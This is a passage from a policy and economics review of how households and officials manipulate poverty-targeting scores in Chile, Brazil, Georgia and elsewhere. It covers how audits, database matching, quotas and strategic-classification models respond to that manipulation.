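All three differences lowered scores, though some of the gap may be real, since five years separate the two sources and families with a disabled member had more reason to apply. The ministry told the public which vulnerabilities the new score took into account, websites taught people how to manipulate it, and some municipal teams helped residents get low scores, since the central government paid for the benefits. By January 2010, 22.5 percent of all Chileans had scores meant to identify the poorest tenth.

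Chile then designed another form, the Ficha Social, and interviewed about two million households before shelving it. About six million people had records under both systems, and their answers were similar. The new form recorded a disabled member in 37.7 percent of households, compared with 40.1 percent for the old one. The answers matched partly because interviewers brought the old records with them and many households updated those at the same time. Still, there is no sign that the new form made people more truthful.

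The present registry relies more on government records, but households still report who lives with whom. *10 años del RSH* (2026), a review by the think tank LyD, finds that one-person households rose from 23 percent of the registry in 2016 to 51 percent in 2025. The 2025 share amounts to about 4.7 million households, but the review's population and census figures imply that only about 1.6 million people in Chile live alone. As in Brazil, people seem to have registered separately from relatives they live with. Contreras and Figueroa (2018) surveyed municipal teams in two regions and also concluded that families were still giving distorted information.

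LyD also points out that 55 percent of registered people are in the bracket for the poorest 40 percent, and suggests that understated incomes and household sizes may be the reason. But part of the excess comes from the government's November 2023 change to the formula, which could move households into that bracket without any misreporting. CNN Chile reported at the time that almost 360,000 households were due to move into it.

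### Questions and inspections that nobody can predict

The best evidence on unpredictability comes from inspections rather than benefits. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2019) reports a randomized trial with Chilean vendors who sold fish illegally, and used mystery shoppers to track them. Inspections reduced illegal sales more when their schedule was unpredictable. More frequent inspections should have kept vendors from shifting sales to other days, but they backfired because vendors learned faster and cheated more effectively. A campaign to inform consumers achieved two-thirds of the gains of the best inspection scheme, and the government chose to expand the campaign instead.

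The result applies most easily to home visits and audits, which a household also can't prepare for if it doesn't know when they will happen. It may also be a reason for caution about repeat interviews, which could let households practice. A household interviewed every few years has little chance to do so, but families in Chile and Georgia could ask for another interview, and in Chile a new one usually lowered the score.

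It carries over less well to the questions themselves, because a family hears each question before it has to answer. Suppose the television question appears on one form in ten, and an owner who is asked it can get the 720-dollar benefit only by saying no. In the earlier example, doing without a television was as bad as losing 100 dollars. Giving it up in advance now gains the family only 72 dollars on average, so the family keeps it. But if the interviewer asks, a false answer is worth the full 720 dollars. Random questions can therefore protect families from giving up useful things, and make coaching harder, without doing much to stop lies told on the spot.

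A government could also publish its rule but leave part of the decision to chance. Braverman and Garg (2020) show in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* that randomness can make decisions more accurate and more efficient when applicants have a single score that they can change at a cost.

Suppose a benefit is worth 720 dollars and lowering a score by one point costs a family 60 dollars. With a public cutoff of 72, every family up to 12 points above it would gain by paying to get under. The government could lower the cutoff to 60 to allow for this, but then a poor family with a score of 71 would have to spend 660 dollars to get the benefit. Instead, it could let the chance of acceptance fall steadily from 100 percent at a score of 64 to zero at 80. Each point is then worth 720/16 = 45 dollars, which is less than it costs, so no family pays to lower its score.

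The lottery's drawback is that a family with a score of 71 has only a 56 percent chance of getting in, while a slightly richer one at 73 has a 44 percent chance, which may be hard to defend in public. The lottery also fails when lying is cheap. A family that can spend 5 dollars to hide a television worth 9 points still raises its expected benefit by 405 dollars.

### What a new formula costs

Collecting new answers is expensive. Colombia budgeted about 133 billion pesos (about 44 million dollars) for SISBEN IV. The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) says the 2011 records went out of date because of the high cost of data collection.

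Some households lose benefits even though nothing in their lives has changed. Suppose televisions become common, and refitting the invented formula from the first section cuts their weight from 9 to 2 and raises the starting value from 70 to 72. The family that scored 76 with its television now scores 71 and qualifies. A neighbor without a television who scored 71 now scores 73 and loses the benefit. The new formula may be more accurate on average, but the neighbor can't see that.

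Such losses can become a political problem. In Chile, routine score updates ended some families' benefits while interviewers were collecting answers for a new form, the Ficha Social, and people blamed the form. The minister announced in March 2012 that scores would not rise for a year, but the complaints still became an issue in the 2013 presidential campaign.

A government can make these jumps smaller by combining old and new evidence. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* notes that ordinary refitting discards what earlier surveys showed about the weights, and proposes using the earlier estimates as a starting point. If the old survey put the weight on owning a television at 9, the new one puts it at 5, and both are equally precise, the combined weight is 7. Combining the estimates makes sampling error in one survey less likely to move families across the cutoff, but it also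 delays the correction to the weight if owning a television has stopped predicting consumption.

Changing a formula also makes it harder to tell whether targeting has improved. The first three versions of SISBEN all ran from 0 to 100, but a score of 40 meant something different in each. The fourth uses lettered groups, and officials warn people not to convert old scores into them. A government can separate changes in households from changes in the formula only by scoring the same answers with both versions, so it has to keep asking some of the old questions.

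## Checking what households report

A household that knows the questions in advance can prepare false answers, even if the government often changes the formula. Verification compares those answers with evidence the household doesn't control, such as a payroll record or what a visitor sees in the kitchen. Each kind of check covers only some of the facts on the form, and the burden falls on different people depending on the check.

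| Check | Catches | Misses | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home visit | Large assets, housing quality, relatives at home | Income, small objects, anyone who is out | Governments, for staff and vehicles |
| Documents | False identity, age or address | Facts without paperwork, such as a shared budget | Applicants, especially those without papers |
| Database match | Formal wages, pensions, deaths | Informal earnings, most living arrangements | Families whose official record is wrong or old |
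| Random audit | Whatever the auditor can establish | Lies in the files not picked | Governments, and honest families wrongly accused |
| Neighbors' reports | Visible living standards, who lives where | Private income, and lies told for friends | Neighbors who make enemies, and people with few friends |

Brazil used most of these checks in 2023, after a flat minimum payment per family had given relatives a reason to register separately.

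### Brazil's income records

In June 2023, Brazil's social development ministry copied income data from the national social insurance database into the registry files of 18.5 million people in 15.3 million families. Controladoria-Geral da União, the federal comptroller, reports that this removed 303,000 beneficiaries from the July payroll of Bolsa Família. Another 1.48 million moved to a transitional rule. The news site Brasil de Fato explains that this rule lets a family whose income rises above the limit keep half its benefit for up to two years, unless its income reaches a second, higher limit. The new data therefore reduced payments, rather than ending them, for about five in six of those affected.

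The match didn't require home visits, but a mismatch doesn't prove that someone lied. They may have found a job since their last interview, and much of the registry was out of date. Social insurance records also leave out informal earnings, so a cleaner with a formal contract can lose her benefit through a match while a street vendor who earns the same amount keeps his.

Databases are less useful for finding out who lives together. The comptroller's staff looked for one-person families that had recently shared a registration, had a marriage certificate, or had a relative at the same address. They flagged 5.4 million, or 36 percent of all one-person families in the registry. But they didn't check whether the 571,187 people with marriage certificates had since divorced, and the data omitted most marriages before 2015. About 14 percent of one-person families had the same address as more than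 four other registered families, often because a vague address covers many homes. Two brothers in one house can also count as separate families if they don't share income and expenses. The flagged families are therefore worth visiting, but their records aren't necessarily false.

### Signatures and home visits

Since August 2023, anyone registering as a one-person family has had to sign a declaration that their information is true. Office staff mostly collected the signatures, but they told the auditors that a declaration alone would not prevent false statements. A signature may help prove bad faith later, but that matters only if someone investigates and a penalty follows.

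The comptroller's separate audit of the Federal District, CGU's *Relatório de Avaliação* (2023), suggests that penalties were rare. Local managers said the harshest sanction was removal from the registry, and people often registered again at another office and got their benefits back. The managers therefore advised staff to block the payments but keep the proven false record on file.

In the national audit, 96 percent of local managers considered home visits essential for finding out who lives with whom. Yet 51 percent said their municipality made fewer visits than it needed, and 41 percent said it made none. In Olinda, two teams hoped to make ten visits a day but completed 96 in three months.

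Managers blamed a shortage of staff and vehicles. But in March 2023 the ministry had sent municipalities 199 million reais to correct one-person records and find poor families missing from the registry. By the second half of October, 32 of the 60 places audited had spent none of it. Some hadn't finished their spending plans or didn't know which expenses the rules allowed. Managers in Cabedelo and Serra Azul didn't know the money had arrived.

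Some of the municipalities that did spend the money carried out visits. Rio Tinto, for example, hired five social workers, who visited 383 one-person families. Some obstacles were not financial. Auditors had trouble finding people in all 60 places, often because addresses were incomplete or old. In Rio de Janeiro and Salvador, they had to hold most or all of their interviews in offices because of security concerns. Many interviewers also objected to inspecting people's homes because they thought it would damage the trust they needed when registering families.

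The auditors' own visits to people with suspicious records were more productive. In 14 places, at least 80 percent of the people sampled appeared to live with someone else, though in Peruíbe only 5 percent did. Matching records first can therefore help a program choose which homes to visit.

Visitors also depend partly on what people tell them. In Nova Iguaçu, one person claimed to live alone while their grandmother, who also lived there, was in the house. In Fortaleza, the auditors classified four people as living alone based on interviews with relatives they found at the address. A visit by local staff doesn't protect against misreporting if the staff are involved in it. In Tucuruí, one of the people with a doubtful record was a municipal registry operator who had received Bolsa Família on top of a salary.

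### A quota for people who live alone

In 2023 the ministry also stopped admitting new one-person families to Bolsa Família in municipalities where such families already made up more than 16 percent of beneficiary families. About 16 percent of all Brazilian homes have one resident, but the share among poor families in a particular town may be quite different.

This cap limits new one-person families based on the share a town already has, without checking whether the applicant lives alone. Suppose a town has 1,000 beneficiary families, 200 of them registered as one person, and half of those 200 registrations are false. A widow who lives alone would be turned away because the town's 20 percent share is over the limit. The 100 falsely registered families would keep their benefits, since the cap applies only to new ones. In a town where the share is 12 percent, a man who lives with his wife could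 register as living alone and be accepted.

The ministry told the news agency Agência Pública that it exempts several groups from the cap, including Indigenous people, waste pickers and people at risk of food insecurity. It also exempts anyone whose record an interviewer has created or updated at their home. The widow can therefore get in if an interviewer registers her at home, but many towns make no home visits. By early 2025, 3,606 of Brazil's 5,571 municipalities were over the cap, and the ministry could not say how many people the cap had kept out.

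The number of one-person families receiving Bolsa Família fell from 4.9 million in 2023 to 3.9 million in February 2025. The removal of false registrations probably explains only part of the fall. A social worker pointed out that someone living alone who earns 300 reais from odd jobs in a month is over the income limit of 218 reais but still poor. The ministry also started deleting about two million one-person records in December 2023 because people had not put them in order during the year. Some of those people may have been lying, but others may never have received notice that they had to act.

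Tomazelli (2026), in *Beneficiários unipessoais voltam a crescer no Bolsa Família perto da eleição*, reports that the number of one-person beneficiaries started rising again in 2026, an election year, after the government's checks had reduced it. Grandi (2026), in *Bolsa Família dispara em julho com 3,9 milhões de cadastros unipessoais*, puts the number at 3.9 million in July. In some places, one-person families still make up a smaller share of the wider registry than they did at the time of the audit. In Salvador, their share fell from 45 percent in August 2023 to 39 percent in June 2026, according to the comptroller's figures and Bahia Notícias' *Atualização do Cadastro Único para BPC e Bolsa Família de famílias unipessoais*.

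The government has relaxed its checks. Bahia Notícias reports that people can now update a one-person record without a home visit. Machado da Costa (2026), in *Pente-fino de Bolsa Família e BPC fica para depois das eleições*, reported in early August that until July 2027 no family could lose Bolsa Família for lack of a visit. That postponement probably came too late to explain a rise already visible in July. The rise could reflect more relatives registering separately, or more people who really live alone joining the programme. The postponement protects both groups from losing benefits for lack of a visit.

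### What neighbors know and whom they favor

Neighbors often know who sleeps in a house and who has just bought a motorcycle. In *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022) tested how useful such knowledge is in India. They asked owners of very small businesses to rank one another, gave cash grants to randomly chosen owners, and compared the rankings with the returns on the grants. The average return was 9.4 percent a month, but owners ranked in the top third earned an estimated 24 to 30 percent a month.

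When people learned that their rankings could influence who got a grant, they favored their friends and relatives, and the rankings became less accurate. Paying people for accuracy reduced this distortion. The researchers based each payment on how a person's report compared with those of others in the group, so they didn't need to know the true answer.

Poverty programs may find it harder to get accurate reports from neighbors. The Indian rankings were mainly used to find promising businesses, not poor households, and neighbors who expect a large benefit could agree on what to report and collect both the benefit and the payments for accuracy.

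*Efficiency, Legitimacy, and Impacts of Targeting Methods* (Premand and Schnitzer, 2021) reports on a randomized trial that tested community selection for an actual cash transfer program in Niger. The study found that a proxy means test identified households with low consumption better than villagers did, while the two methods did about equally well on other measures of welfare. It also found that manipulation and gaps in villagers' knowledge affected the community's choices.

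### How much auditing stops a lie

An audit can also influence families that nobody visits, if they fear being next. Let *B* be the value of a false claim, *q* the chance of an audit that uncovers it, and *F* the penalty. If liars keep the benefit even when caught, lying doesn't pay when

qF > B.

Most programs also stop the benefit. A liar then gains *B* only by escaping, so lying doesn't pay when qF > (1 − q)B, which is the same as

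q(B + F) > B.

With the 720-dollar benefit from the earlier examples and a 20 percent chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed 3,600 dollars under the first rule and 2,880 under the second. If liars who are caught only lose the benefit, as the managers in Brazil's Federal District described, the second condition can never hold, because they have nothing to lose by trying even if detection is certain. This may help explain why so many car owners in Mexico denied having a car even though the program visited every applicant who passed the first screening.

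In *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020), Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik study how to use a limited number of audits. In their model, the government already knows some of an applicant's traits and the applicant reports the rest. The scoring rule is public. An applicant caught lying loses the benefit and pays a fine. Estornell et al. prove that without audits, the only way to make everyone truthful is to ignore the self-reported traits.

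When everyone past a fixed cutoff gets the benefit, the best policy is to audit all suspicious reports with equal probability. A report is suspicious if it qualifies the applicant but, given what the government already knows, a truthful report might not have. Suppose a program audits 30 percent of people who say they have no car, but only 10 percent of people who say they live alone. Anyone who could qualify with either lie would claim to live alone, so the program should shift audits toward that claim until both claims are equally likely to be audited.

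This policy minimizes the most anyone could gain by lying while everyone else tells the truth, though that gain may still be positive. With 1,000 suspicious reports and 200 audits, each liar has a 20 percent chance of being caught, so the fine must be at least 2,880 dollars to deter lying. If payroll records confirm 600 of the reports, the same 200 audits cover half of the remaining 400, and a fine of 720 dollars is enough. Database matching can therefore make home visits a stronger deterrent even if it catches no liars.

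The problem is harder when a fixed number of places goes to the highest-ranked applicants, because catching one liar gives the place to someone else. Estornell and colleagues prove that finding the best audit policy is then computationally intractable in general, even with four applicants. Auditing the winners at random still comes within a known distance of the best policy. With 1,000 places, 200 audits and a fine worth twice the benefit, the largest gain from lying exceeds that under the best policy by at most 1 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.4 of the benefit.

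Brazil's comptroller visited the people who looked most likely to have false records, rather than choosing people at random. This finds more errors per visit, but a couple whose records match none of the warning signs has little reason to expect a visit. A program can reserve some visits for a random sample of the other suspicious reports, which would also help it estimate how common false answers are.

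Estornell and colleagues assume that audits never accuse an honest person. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, allow for such mistakes. Suppose auditors wrongly accuse honest families one-tenth as often as they catch liars, and anyone accused loses the 720-dollar benefit and pays the 2,880-dollar fine. At a 20 percent audit rate, an honest family has a 2 percent chance of losing 3,600 dollars, so it loses 72 dollars on average. Doubling the audit rate doubles that loss, even though lying was already unprofitable at 20 percent. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, social welfare is therefore highest when audits are just frequent enough to deter lying, provided that stopping the lies is worth the harm to honest people. If the expected loss is large enough, qualified people stop applying.

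Raising the audit rate to 50 percent and cutting the fine to 720 dollars would deter lying equally well. An honest family's average loss would still be 72 dollars, but a wrongly accused family would lose 1,440 dollars instead of 3,600. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that an institution will prefer harsh penalties and few audits unless it counts the harm to people it wrongly accuses, in which case it will audit more and punish less. Poor families also can't pay very large fines, which gives welfare programs another reason to rely more on detection.

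### Eligible people lost to checks

Programs can count the errors they catch more easily than the eligible people they discourage, because a family that gives up on the paperwork leaves no error for an auditor to find. In the Federal District, managers said that demand from one-person families, including repeated checks, was overloading their offices and could leave other families in need without help.

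Researchers can estimate some of these hidden losses using changes to SNAP, the US food assistance program. States could drop the program's limit on assets, and some also raised its income limit from 130 percent of the poverty line to as much as 200 percent. Han and Wu compared states that made these changes at different times, focusing on households without elderly or disabled members. Raising the income limit increased enrollment by 1.8 percentage points, or 22 percent.

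Only 0.8 points of the increase came from households that the higher limit made eligible. The other 1.0 point came from households that already qualified, with incomes well below the old limit. Over the first three years, all of the increase among these households occurred at recertification, when recipients must show again that they qualify. Han and Wu suggest that caseworkers may examine a file less closely when the income is far below the limit, and that families may be more willing to do the paperwork when they are surer of qualifying.

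If these estimates are right, the old limit and its checks kept out slightly more eligible households than ineligible ones, among those that would have enrolled under the higher limit. But the estimate for eligible households is imprecise, and the true effect could be much smaller. The states changed the limit rather than the paperwork, so the study does not directly measure the effect of removing a document or an interview.

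The asset test kept out better-off households. When states relaxed it, the average number of food hardships, such as skipping meals, fell by 25 percent among eligible households, because the newly eligible ones had fewer. Relaxing the test didn't noticeably reduce administrative costs per case, although many people expect simpler rules to save money. Han and Wu could not tell whether the test had also discouraged eligible households, because states that dropped it often stopped collecting data on assets.

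## How the evidence fits the standard model of strategic classification

Earlier sections assumed that households change an answer if the expected gain exceeds the cost. The standard model of strategic classification adds an institution that knows this and chooses its decision rule accordingly. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) set out the model in *Strategic Classification*, with school admissions as their example. The number of books in a home predicts how well a child does at school, but if a school admits children on that basis, parents can buy books that nobody reads.

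The institution moves first and publishes a rule *f*. It knows how traits are distributed in the population and what it costs to change them. Each person with traits *x* then chooses the traits *x′* that maximize

f(x′) − c(x, x′),

where *f(x′)* is the value of the decision that *x′* would bring and *c(x, x′)* is the cost of changing from *x* to *x′*. The institution wants its decisions to match what people deserve given their original traits, so it picks the rule that comes closest after everyone has responded.

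Suppose a benefit worth 6 is meant for households with a score of 47 or less, and lowering a score by one point costs 2. If the cutoff is 47, a household at 49 lowers its score to 47, because it pays 4 and gains 6. A household at 51 would have to pay 8, so it stays where it is. At 50 the cost equals the gain, and Hardt and colleagues assume that indifferent households don't move. Every household above 47 but below 50 therefore moves to 47.

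The institution can anticipate this and lower the cutoff to 44. Households between 44 and 47 then move down to 44, while those above 47 would lose more than they gain by moving. The program pays the households it meant to pay, except that any at exactly 47 are now indifferent between moving and staying.

This works only if everyone can move. Some households may not know the rule, and others may refuse to lie. With 100 households at each point of the score, the errors are:

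| Cutoff | Households able to move | Wrongly paid | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | All | 300 | 0 |
| 44 | All | 0 | 0 |
| 47 | Half | 150 | 0 |
| 44 | Half | 0 | 150 |

If half can move, every cutoff between 44 and 47 also produces 150 errors, so a stricter rule only replaces inclusion errors with exclusion errors. If fewer than half can move, a stricter rule increases total errors. In Georgia, about 12 percent of the families expected just above the cutoff were missing. If 12 percent moved in this example, the program would wrongly pay 36 households with a cutoff of 47 and wrongly refuse 264 with a cutoff of 44.

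### The cost to people who qualify

Even if everyone can move, the 300 households between 44 and 47 incur an average cost of 3, half the value of the benefit, to get something they were always meant to have. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) call this kind of cost the social burden. They define it as the average, over all qualified people, of the lowest cost at which each could get accepted, whether or not the person incurs it. For a broad class of cost functions, they prove that if an institution becomes more accurate than it would be by ignoring gaming, it also increases this burden.

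The burden also falls unevenly. If one group of households had to spend 4 per point instead of 2, its members between 44 and 47 would need to spend 6 on average. Those above 45.5 would have to spend more than the benefit is worth, so they would lose it. Milli and colleagues prove that the gap in burden between such groups widens as the cutoff gets stricter. The gap also widens this way if qualified members of one group tend to have less favorable traits. They find this pattern in American credit scores, where Black borrowers who repaid their loans had lower scores than white borrowers who did.

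They suggest a cutoff between the two extremes for aid after natural disasters, because people in need may find it very hard to change their traits, but false claims use up scarce money. The example in which 12 percent of households move suggests that a poverty program should often stay close to the lenient end.

### Who changes the score, and by how much

The standard model assumes that the person being scored chooses which traits to change and bears the burden of changing them. The clearest evidence from Colombia points instead to changes made by officials.

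A clerk can enter a score of 31 as easily as 47, but in the worked example a household at 52 would incur a cost of 42 to reach 31, for a benefit worth 6. The roughly 45,000 people the municipality recorded at 31 on one day are therefore hard to explain as household behavior in this model.

*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) shows that the standard model predicts a spike in the distribution of scores exactly at the cutoff and an empty band just beyond it. American credit scores from 2003 show neither at 620, a common cutoff for the best loans, although not all lenders used it. Restaurant ratings on Yelp show no significant jump at the points where the site rounds up to the next half star, even though restaurants can plant fake reviews.

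New York's high school exit exams showed jumps at the passing scores because teachers adjusted grades so that students would pass. The jumps disappeared after grading reforms around 2012. Like the officials in Colombia, these teachers knew the rule and controlled the score. The sharp jumps that the standard model predicts for applicants have thus appeared most clearly where someone other than the applicant manipulated the score.

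The evidence from Georgia fits the model better, since families asked for the new interviews and their final scores clustered below 65,000. But the number of families just above the cutoff was still 87 to 89 percent of the expected number, while the model predicts none there. Differences in cost between households don't fully explain this. If the cost per point ranged from 2 to 12 in the worked example, every household within half a point of the cutoff would still change its score to qualify.

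A fixed burden would explain more than one that grows with each point. A family that asks for another interview takes on some trouble and some risk of losing its benefits, whether it is one point over the cutoff or a thousand. This might also explain why scores didn't visibly bunch at 57,000 or 60,000, where less money was at stake. If the burden grew with each point, the smaller amount should still have produced a cluster, only a smaller one. Georgian families also couldn't choose their new scores, because an interviewer collected the answers again. McConnell and Millán-Quijano use a model based on the economics of crime, in which families differ in their willingness to manipulate, and researchers can't observe these differences.

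The evidence from Brazil's public income limit comes closest to fitting the prediction that people move only as far as they must to qualify. Many of those who had clustered at the old limit moved up when the limit rose.

### Whether people can work out the best response

The standard model assumes that people know the rule. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) names benefit eligibility as a setting that suits such models, because people can anticipate the rule and adjust to it. This reasoning is reasonable for Denmark's published savings limit, but much less so for Indonesia's secret formula.

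Even people who know a formula may respond badly to it. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, showed 100 Americans a chart with the true weights of a college admissions algorithm. Participants had to divide 10 hours of preparation among the parts of an application, such as the résumé and the cover letter. The more hours they put into one part, the less each further hour improved it. This is how many found a best answer:

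| Parts of the application | Equal weights | Unequal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 21 of 27 | 5 of 24 |
| Four | 14 of 25 | 1 of 24 |

When the weights were unequal, people spent too little time on the most important part. On average, they fell short by about two hours when there were two parts and four hours when there were four. In the hardest version, 18 of the 24 people spent time on the least important part, though any time spent there was wasted.

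The participants were paid by the hour to advise on an imaginary application, and families seeking a real benefit may try harder. The participants also had to divide up effort, while a family that wants to look poor can deny owning anything. Still, Indonesia's reconstructed formula has 82 variables with unequal weights, so publishing it would probably not lead many families to the easiest combination of changes. In a field experiment in Kenya that Jagadeesan and colleagues cite, people who saw the weights tended to change their behavior in the right direction, but their responses varied widely.

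### What a change costs

Costs differ between traits as well as between people, and the standard model can allow for this. In Georgia, for example, livestock is easier to hide than land. Suppose hiding a cow costs 6 and lowers a household's score by 3 points, while falsifying the record of a field costs 20 and lowers it by 4. A household that needs to lower its score by 3 points will hide the cow, and the institution can anticipate that choice if it knows both costs.

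Finding the best rule is harder when costs can take any form. Hardt and colleagues prove that even getting close to the best rule is then computationally intractable in general. They give an efficient method for costs of the form

c(x, x′) = max(0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)),

which they call separable. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) criticizes this assumption as unrealistic. It implies that, for any two sets of traits, changing from one to the other is free in at least one direction. Take a family with a cow and no television, and another with a television and no cow. To pass for the other, each would have to hide one thing and pretend to own the other, and the assumption requires that one of the two families can do this at no cost.

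The Mexican applicants who claimed toilets they didn't have contradict a more basic assumption, that people lose nothing by leaving their traits as they are. If embarrassment was the reason, as Martinelli and Parker think, these applicants would have lost something by answering truthfully. A government that tightens its cutoff to allow for hidden cars will then further harm families that exaggerated what they had.

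### One applicant who becomes two

Hardt and colleagues assume a fixed population in which each person's traits *x* change to one new set *x′*. A Brazilian couple who registered as two families turned one applicant into two and could receive twice the benefit. Standard models cannot represent this change in the number of applicants. Jagadeesan and colleagues' much more general framework can reproduce almost any pattern of responses, but only if the share of people who qualify stays the same, and splitting a household can change that share.

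A stricter income limit wouldn't stop such splitting if both partners have little or no income. The gain comes from the payment schedule, so the government could remove it by paying two adults the same amount whether they register together or apart.

### When gaming does harm

In Georgia, the families that responded to the cutoff were somewhat poorer than others near it. The usual worry about misreporting, which Nguyen (2023) describes, is instead that better-off households pretend to be eligible and the money goes to people who aren't poor.

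This is consistent with the standard model, which counts a decision as correct if it matches the household's true status. The worked example had no measurement error, but real scores are noisy, so gaming can correct an exclusion error. With a cutoff of 47, gaming improves accuracy if more than half of the households that move below it are really poor. Ebrahimi and colleagues likewise prove that an institution can do worse when people are bad at gaming, because the people who fall short may be qualified.

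Theorists also distinguish gaming, which changes the prediction but not the outcome it is meant to predict, from improvement, which changes the outcome itself. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) attributes this distinction to Kleinberg and Raghavan and to Miller and others. In its example, a programmer who wants a job interview can make herself look more skilled with a tool that generates daily activity on the code-sharing site GitHub, or become more skilled by earning a master's degree.

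The distinction between gaming and improvement gives odd results for poverty scores, because the "qualified" people are the poor ones. A family that hides its television is gaming, and so is one that sells it while its income and other spending stay the same, even though the sale is real and the family has lost something it valued. A parent who works fewer hours to qualify changes the outcome, because the family becomes poorer. The formal definition counts this as improvement, and the program's decision to pay the family is accurate. Denmark's pensioners were in a similar position, because they had actually reduced the savings that the rule measured.

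A government that only measures accuracy would therefore rather a parent gave up work than hid a television. Most people would probably prefer the opposite, at least if the family hiding the television is poor.

*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people who can manipulate, improve or do nothing. If improving is very hard, everyone who responds does so by manipulating. The hidden televisions in Indonesia fit a similar pattern, since hiding a television is easier than going without one.

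### Models of imperfect responses

Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a model called noisy response, in which each person responds optimally to a slightly wrong version of the rule. Suppose the true cutoff is 47 and three households have scores of 48.5. The first thinks the cutoff is 46, so it lowers its score to 46 at a cost of 5, which is further than it needed to go. The second thinks the cutoff is 48, lowers its score to 48 at a cost of 1, and is refused. The third thinks the cutoff is 49 and does nothing because it believes it already qualifies. Over many households, such mistakes smooth out the spike at the cutoff and leave some people in the band just above it, which would be empty under the standard model.

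A model with noisy responses fits the smooth credit scores and the families left above Georgia's cutoff better than the standard model does. The best cutoff is also less strict when responses are noisy, which helps the honest households between 44 and 47. For decisions based on a single score, Jagadeesan and colleagues compare all models in which nobody spends more than the benefit is worth and loosening the cutoff never causes anyone to be refused. Under mild conditions, none of these models leads to a stricter cutoff or a higher social burden than the standard model. Adding noise doesn't explain Colombia's clerks or Brazil's split families, because each applicant in the model still changes only their own traits.

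An institution could estimate the noise by surveying people about what they think the rule is. But the model assumes that people's guesses are centered on the true rule, and the interviews in which Latin Americans credited luck or God's will suggest that many don't think in terms of a rule at all. Noise also poorly explains the false claims about toilets in Mexico. If applicants had wrongly believed that a toilet would help them, larger benefits should have led to more false claims, but Martinelli and Parker found fewer.

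*Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) replaces random mistakes with three biases from psychology: people feel losses more strongly than gains, judge outcomes against a personal reference point and exaggerate small chances. Suppose households in the worked example feel each unit of cost twice as strongly. They then move at most 1.5 points, so under a cutoff of 44, those between 45.5 and 47 don't move and are refused. Lv and colleagues call this over-defense, a rule built to withstand gaming that doesn't happen. Under-defense is the opposite case, in which people manipulate more than the institution expected. Exaggerating small chances could explain why Indonesian families hid televisions under a secret formula, but hiding one is so easy that a family with accurate beliefs might do it too.

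Other work drops the assumption that the institution knows everyone's costs. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017), each person has their own cost function, and the institution improves its rule by observing how people respond. The institution also observes whether each decision was correct, which a poverty program can rarely do. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) considers uncertain costs that depend on the rule. Chile had this problem once websites began teaching people how to manipulate its new score.

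Most of these models leave out how responses change over time. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) notes that most previous studies let people respond only once. Denmark's savings response, by contrast, grew over years. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) studies people who can't see the current rule and estimate it from earlier ones. That setting could describe a country whose old formulas have leaked, but not Indonesia, whose formulas have stayed secret.

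*Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to test a formula without predicting behavior. An analyst lists the possible changes, draws a sample of them and counts how often the decision changes. The family in the first section scored 76 against a cutoff of 72. If it can hide its television, worth 9 points, and claim up to two extra children, worth 6 points each, it can submit six different forms, and five of them qualify. The list could also include changes that a clerk might make, so this test can cover part of what happened in Colombia. It finds formulas that are easy to manipulate, but it can't estimate how many households or clerks will try.

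## A formula trained to expect manipulation

A government could find out how far people will change a trait by paying some of them to change it. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) did this with phone use in Nairobi. They paid people small, random amounts to make more calls or send fewer texts, and used the responses to write formulas that account for such changes. They compared these formulas with standard ones, showing the weights to some people and hiding them from others. As far as they know, nobody had tried such a formula with real money at stake before.

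### Fitting a rule to the behavior it will cause

Suppose a program pays people β cents for each text they send. A person who sends *m* more texts than usual earns an extra βm. But extra texts are a nuisance, and each one is more trouble than the last, so the model puts their total burden at cm²/(2γ). Here *c* is the manipulation cost of texting for a typical person, and γ is a personal factor that is higher for people who find manipulation easier. The person stops when the next text would be as much trouble as it is worth, which gives

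m = γβ/c.

Björkegren and colleagues estimate that *c* is about 0.03 for texts. A payment of 1 cent per text should lead a typical person, with a γ of 1, to send 1/0.03 ≈ 33 extra texts, earning 33 cents for about 17 cents' worth of trouble. For calls, *c* is 0.48, so the same payment produces only about two extra calls.

A real formula has several weights. Let β now stand for the whole list of them, and let *C* be a table of costs that also records whether changing one behavior makes another easier to change. Behavior then shifts by γC⁻¹β. If *x* is a person's natural behavior and *y* is what the program would ideally pay that person, an ordinary regression picks the constant α and the weights β that minimize the average of

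(y − α − β′x)².

This assumes that nobody will respond. The robust rule instead minimizes the average of

(y − α − β′(x + γC⁻¹β))².

The weights appear twice because the program uses them to score behavior that they have already changed.

If everyone responded equally, the program would lose no accuracy. Everyone would send 33 extra texts, and the program could subtract 33 cents from the constant. A government could correct reported incomes in the same way if everyone were equally reluctant to lie. People would still waste time sending the extra texts, though.

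The formula is less accurate when people respond to it differently. Suppose two people naturally send 40 texts a week and deserve the same payment, but one has a personal factor of 0.5 and the other 1.5. At 1 cent per text, the first sends 17 extra texts and the second sends 50, so their payments differ by 33 cents. If the program cuts the weight to a tenth of a cent, they send about 2 and 5 extra texts, and their payments differ by a third of a cent. A tenfold cut in the weight thus reduces the distortion a hundredfold. Reducing the weight on an easily changed behavior therefore removes distortion faster than it removes useful information.

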